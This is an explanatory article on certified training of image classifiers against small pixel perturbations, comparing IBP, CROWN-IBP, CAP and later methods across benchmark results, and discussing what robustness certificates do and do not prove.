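Training model O took 17 minutes with IBP, an hour with CROWN-IBP and almost two days with CAP. The paper describes methods like CAP as sometimes hundreds of times slower than IBP, but the largest ratio in its timings is about 156. On a small network such as model B, CAP took only about twice as long as CROWN-IBP.

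With ten classes, a CROWN-IBP step could in theory take nine times as long as an IBP step. The measured ratio is lower, partly because most runs (but not those at 2/255) skip the backward pass after the ramp-up, and partly because the extra work makes better use of the GPU. The paper gives only one CIFAR-10 time for the largest model and does not state the radius used.

The method gave similar results without DeepMind's hardware. The team retrained the best CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255 and 8/255 on four consumer graphics cards, which took about 25 hours, calculated from the time in the table. The verified error at 2/255 was 45.50%, compared with 46.03% on 32 TPU cores, and at 8/255 it was 67.11%, compared with 66.94%. The 8/255 network that Google DeepMind released is slightly better than the one in the paper, with a verified error of 66.70% and a standard error of 52.86%.

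All of these experiments used ten classes. IBP had already been used with more. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* includes a network for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, at reduced resolution and ε = 1/255. The network's verified error was 93.87%, against 99.9% for random guessing. According to the auto_LiRPA documentation, loss fusion is essential for using CROWN-IBP with 1,000 classes, or even 200. This later technique bounds the loss directly instead of each margin.

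### What explains the results?

Zhang and colleagues argue that loose early bounds make IBP unstable. To support this, they tracked the average difference between the CROWN-IBP and IBP margin bounds while training two large networks, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. The CROWN-IBP bounds were much tighter when the ramp-up began, and the difference shrank almost to zero as the networks learned weights that suited IBP. This fits their explanation but would not establish it alone. Changing the early bound also improved results on some of the networks where IBP had done badly, which is better evidence.

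Tight bounds cannot be the whole explanation for good training, however. The team trained one small four-layer design with IBP at several radii and then verified each network in three ways:

| IBP-trained network | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN | Verified error, CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
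| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

All three methods give valid proofs, so the lowest figure in each row is the most accurate. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, IBP proved robustness for 89% of the test images, while CROWN, usually the tighter method, proved it for only 35% on the same network. Anyone who checked that network with CROWN alone would badly underestimate its robustness. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Lyu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also reports that CROWN often gives very loose bounds on IBP-trained networks.

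To see why CAP did so badly at large radii, Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with CAP and with CROWN-IBP while raising ε to 0.3. They tracked the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one neuron in the second convolutional layer, which limits how much the layer can widen a box. This sum kept growing under CROWN-IBP but not under CAP, where it began to fall slightly at about ε = 0.2, while the verified error was climbing. In the June version of the experiment, they reported final verified errors of 50% for CAP and 11% for CROWN-IBP.

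They think linear relaxation over-regularises the network because the optimiser tightens the bounds by shrinking the weights, leaving the network too little capacity to classify well. In June they presented this as a finding, but the published paper more accurately calls it a conjecture, since the measurement covers one layer of one network and small weights could be either a cause or a symptom of poor training. The overfitting results offer some indirect support, since a penalty that shrinks the weights helped CROWN-IBP at small radii, where CAP had been competitive.

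They also conjecture that IBP is easier to optimise. The IBP calculation can be written as an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth, whose inputs are the darkest and brightest allowed versions of the image and whose outputs are the lower bounds on the margins. Training the original network on the IBP loss is the same as training this augmented network to classify. CAP's bounds can also be written as a network, but it is more complicated. Some of its steps depend on whether each ReLU is always on, always off or undecided, and these switches have no useful gradient. The equivalence is a mathematical fact, but the team ran no experiment to test whether the simpler form explains why IBP training works, and they describe IBP's success over tighter methods as an open question.

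## Why can looser bounds train better networks, and how does CROWN-IBP stand today?

The 2019 experiments left two results unexplained. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than IBP, but it often gave looser ones on networks trained with IBP. Training with tight bounds also often produced worse networks than training with loose ones.

In 2021, Lyu and colleagues traced the loose CROWN bounds to CROWN's rule for choosing the lines that bound each ReLU. They proved that CROWN with suitable lines is never looser than IBP, which in effect encloses each ReLU between two horizontal lines.

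They also noticed that most neurons die during IBP and CROWN-IBP training. A dead neuron's input stays at or below zero for every allowed version of an image, so it always outputs zero. Dead neurons suit interval arithmetic because they pass on no uncertainty, but they also contribute nothing to the classification. Lyu and colleagues suspected that this limited what the networks could represent, and designed ParamRamp, a replacement for the ReLU that leaves neurons in more varied states.

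### What makes a bound trainable?

The proof about CROWN's lines concerns finished networks, and doesn't explain why tight bounds train badly. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and verified each network with the bound used to train it. They scored tightness on an ordinary MNIST network, by how many images each method could verify as the radius grew. Certified accuracy is 100% minus the verified error, so higher is better:

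| Training bound | Tightness score | Certified accuracy, MNIST, 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Continuous | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% | Yes | Low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% | No | Low |
| CROWN-IBP bound throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% | No | High |
| CAP | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% | Yes | High |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory | No | High |

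In the CROWN-IBP row, β stays at 1, whereas the published method gradually phases out the CROWN-style bound at these radii. hBox tracks linear layers exactly but uses plain intervals for any ReLU whose input range crosses zero. Its bounds are provably at least as tight as IBP's on every network, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP. Since hBox did worse, the optimiser must be missing the good weights.

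Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bounds. One is discontinuity. CROWN switches a ReLU's lower line abruptly when the positive part of the ReLU's input range becomes longer than the negative part. For example, for the unit ReLU(x + w) with x between −1 and 1, CROWN's lower bound is 0 when the weight w is just below zero, but about −1 when w is just above zero. Gradients describe only the slope at the current weights, so they don't reflect this drop.

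The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound can become as the first layer's weights change. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in those weights. CAP and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which depends on the weights, and these slopes combine across layers into a ratio of polynomials whose highest possible degree grows exponentially with depth. This can give the optimiser many more poor solutions to get stuck in. CROWN-IBP lowers the degree by taking the hidden-layer ranges from IBP, but it remains very high.

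The five methods differ in too many ways for the table to separate these causes. A more controlled experiment started from IBP and widened its intervals before each ReLU by an amount that jumped as the interval endpoints moved. With a widening of up to 2, certified accuracy on MNIST was 78.3% when jumps were rare, 68.0% when they were 100 times as frequent, and 11.3% at 1,000 times, which is about what a network would score by always giving the same answer. A constant widening of 2, which is looser but has no jumps, gave 73.4%. So both tightness and continuity mattered. The tight methods were hard to repair because changes that improved one property often damaged another, and none of the modified versions beat IBP.

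If a rough loss surface is the problem, smoothing it should help training with tight bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights drawn from a normal distribution. This average has no jumps, even if the original loss does. Too small a spread leaves the bad minima in place, while too large a spread flattens the good ones as well.

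Computing the average exactly is impossible, so they estimated it. One technique, PGPE, changes the weights at random in opposite directions, compares the losses and moves towards the better side, without using gradients. These are the certified accuracies on a small three-layer network, all checked with the same complete verifier:

| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
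|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in every row, which supports the explanation. But at the two larger radii, ordinary IBP training is still the best of the four. Balauca and colleagues suggest that training at large radii needs the stronger regularisation that loose bounds provide. They also acknowledge that roughness may not be the only cause of the paradox.

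They also tried RGS, a technique that takes less compute and averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the network. On a five-layer network at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.36% with IBP, 53.16% with CROWN and 54.91% with CROWN and RGS, so most of CROWN's advantage here came without smoothing. The paradox is therefore less general than its name suggests. Jovanović's team had tested only large radii, and in the 2019 experiments CROWN-IBP had already done better at 2/255 when it kept its tighter bound to the end.

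The computation required remains an obstacle. RGS only doubles the computation of training with CROWN, but CROWN itself was too computationally demanding for the seven-layer network that most recent work uses.

### How other methods caught up

Three later developments changed the case for CROWN-IBP. The first was Xu and colleagues' loss fusion in 2020, which made CROWN-IBP practical for Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Loss fusion saved computation but did not improve the bounds. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos generally got better results on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion.

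In 2021, Shi and colleagues addressed the instability that CROWN-IBP was meant to fix. They chose starting weights that keep IBP's intervals from exploding, and added regularisation during the ramp-up. They also put batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across a batch of images, before every ReLU, so that fewer neurons were inactive. With a much shorter ramp-up, plain IBP reached 34.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 33.06% for CROWN-IBP in 2020. At 2/255 it reached 52.85%, still slightly below CROWN-IBP's 53.97%. Stability was no longer much of a reason to use the backward pass, though CROWN-IBP kept an advantage at small radii. Zhang and Hsieh, from the CROWN-IBP team, co-authored both this work and loss fusion.

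CROWN-IBP lost that advantage to methods that combine IBP with adversarial attacks. SABR, from 2023, uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation and computes IBP bounds over a small box around it, instead of over the whole allowed range. MTL-IBP, from 2024, adds the loss on a PGD image to the IBP loss, with a weight that controls the balance. DeepMind's disputed CIFAR-10 network had already combined IBP and adversarial attacks in 2018.

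The training losses in SABR and MTL-IBP are not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove that a network is robust. Complete verification after training provides the proofs, which are as valid as any others. At 2/255, the original papers reported certified accuracies of 62.84% for SABR and 63.24% for MTL-IBP, about nine percentage points above CROWN-IBP.

### Re-running the comparison

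For a fairer comparison, Mao and colleagues put the methods in one code library for CTBench in 2025 and tuned each with a grid search. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP certified 57.11% of the test images and IBP certified 55.99%. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP certified 32.59% and IBP 35.28%, so the tighter bound seemed to do harm.

CTBench tuned for certified accuracy, which can favour networks that do poorly on unmodified images. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results in which neither clean nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. They trained 300 networks for each method and benchmark, using an optimiser to choose the settings and quick-to-compute bounds to evaluate the networks. They then ran a complete verifier on the best candidates for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

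They list two results from each front beside earlier work. The table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy:

| Method, clean / certified accuracy | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
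| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP had a clean accuracy of 71.52% and a certified accuracy of 53.97% in 2020. Tuning and newer components have since raised clean accuracy by about five points and certified accuracy by about seven. It is still about three and a half points behind MTL-IBP on both measures, but it beats plain IBP by seven points in clean accuracy and five in certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, its certified accuracy is barely higher than IBP's and far below that of methods that use attacks.

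At 8/255, certified accuracies differ by less than one point. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that IBP and CROWN-IBP are the best choices there for higher clean accuracy. Their listed results don't show this for CROWN-IBP, whose other entry has 55.11% clean and 33.77% certified accuracy, both lower than the 55.29% and 34.49% of an MTL-IBP network. Any advantage must be at still higher clean accuracies, and it is probably small. Certified accuracy at this radius has improved by only about two points since 2020.

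The search also supports the original settings for β, which stayed at 1 for 2/255 and fell to 0 for 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues let the optimiser choose the final value of β and found that it strongly affected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. High values worked best at 2/255, and values near zero were essential at 8/255. Gradually reducing κ, the weight on the ordinary loss, was also important, although later work had largely abandoned it. This may partly explain why CROWN-IBP looked so weak in CTBench at 8/255.

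One of the older results in the comparison is doubtful. Kaulen and colleagues list 46.29% clean and 33.38% certified accuracy at 8/255 for the 2020 paper. The best network in that paper's main comparison had 45.98% and 33.06%, and the slightly better one that DeepMind released had 47.14% and 33.30%. The listed numbers may come from a later retraining. They differ from the main comparison by about a third of a point, too little to change any conclusion.

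### How far can the new scores be trusted?

Better settings for CROWN-IBP account for only part of the improvement since 2020. The new networks also have seven layers with batch normalisation, and use the starting weights and regularisation from Shi and colleagues. In 2020, Zhang's team checked each image with a single calculation of bounds. The newer results use a complete verifier, which keeps splitting the problem into smaller cases until it finds an answer or runs out of time.

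Complete verification helps some methods much more than others. To check their software, Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks for 2/255 with settings from earlier papers and verified them using CROWN alone. CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, at 53.97%, followed by IBP at 53.21%, MTL-IBP at 50.09% and SABR at 46.29%. MTL-IBP and SABR had much better clean accuracy, at about 80% compared with 67%. But their lead in certified accuracy depended on the complete verifier, which took 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks in the main comparison and 1,585 for SABR. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds per image reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues argue that research should return to networks that need little compute to verify, which would suit CROWN-IBP.

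A more serious problem is that they tuned on the test images, as is common in this field. This favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they tuned on a separate fifth of the training set instead, every method's front at 2/255 was worse, and they concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overstated performance. Chance also affects the results, because the search trained each candidate only once. Results varied by at most about half a point between repeated runs, so they disregard differences of half a point or less.

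That margin is relevant to two newer methods that use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teachers are adversarially trained networks, which are accurate but almost impossible to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. Its method, CC-Dist, averaged 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy over six runs at 2/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities while under attack. Its method, AD-CERT, reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy.

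AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is only about half a point above that of the tuned MTL-IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT certified 28.19%, above every CTBench score but below the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues got from MTL-IBP. Set-up also affects the results, since CC-Dist certified 59.80% at 2/255 when Melis and colleagues retrained it with their own teacher and settings, almost five points less than De Palma had reported.

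At 8/255, AD-CERT reached 35.84% certified accuracy, the highest of these results for a ReLU network. SortNet, an older design whose outputs cannot change faster than its inputs, reached 40.39% with similar clean accuracy. The slow progress at this radius may therefore reflect the limits of ReLU networks rather than of certified training in general, as De Palma also suspects.

The leading ReLU methods all train with IBP bounds, and none uses the CROWN-style backward pass in its loss. Methods descended from CROWN are now mainly used for verification. Kaulen's and Melis's teams checked their networks with α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with a complete search.

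### What does a certificate leave unproved?

The certificates in all these comparisons cover one kind of attack, changing each pixel value by at most ε. A certificate for 8/255 covers changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, but not changing a single one by 9/255. It also doesn't generally cover rotating or shifting the image, even if a person would barely notice, and it doesn't address attacks on the training data or theft of the model.

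Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate is easy to misread, even within its scope. It proves that the network's answer stays the same near a given input, but not that the answer is correct. Researchers measuring certified accuracy know the true labels and count only correct answers. A deployed system has no labels to check against, and it can certify the wrong class for an image that an attacker has already altered.

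How much this matters depends on how far the attacker can alter the image. If the change is no larger than ε and the altered image has a certificate for ε, the original lies within the certified distance. The network must then have given both images the same label, so the attack achieved nothing. Cullen and colleagues accept this point. But an attacker who goes beyond ε can push the image so far into the wrong class that the wrong label is certified too. The guarantee therefore depends on assuming that attackers stay within ε, and nothing in the mathematics supports that assumption. Publishing certificates may even help attackers by letting them rule out places to search.

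Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences, so that certification becomes what they call "security theater". This is a prediction about how people will behave, and they call for research into how the way certificates are presented affects what users expect.
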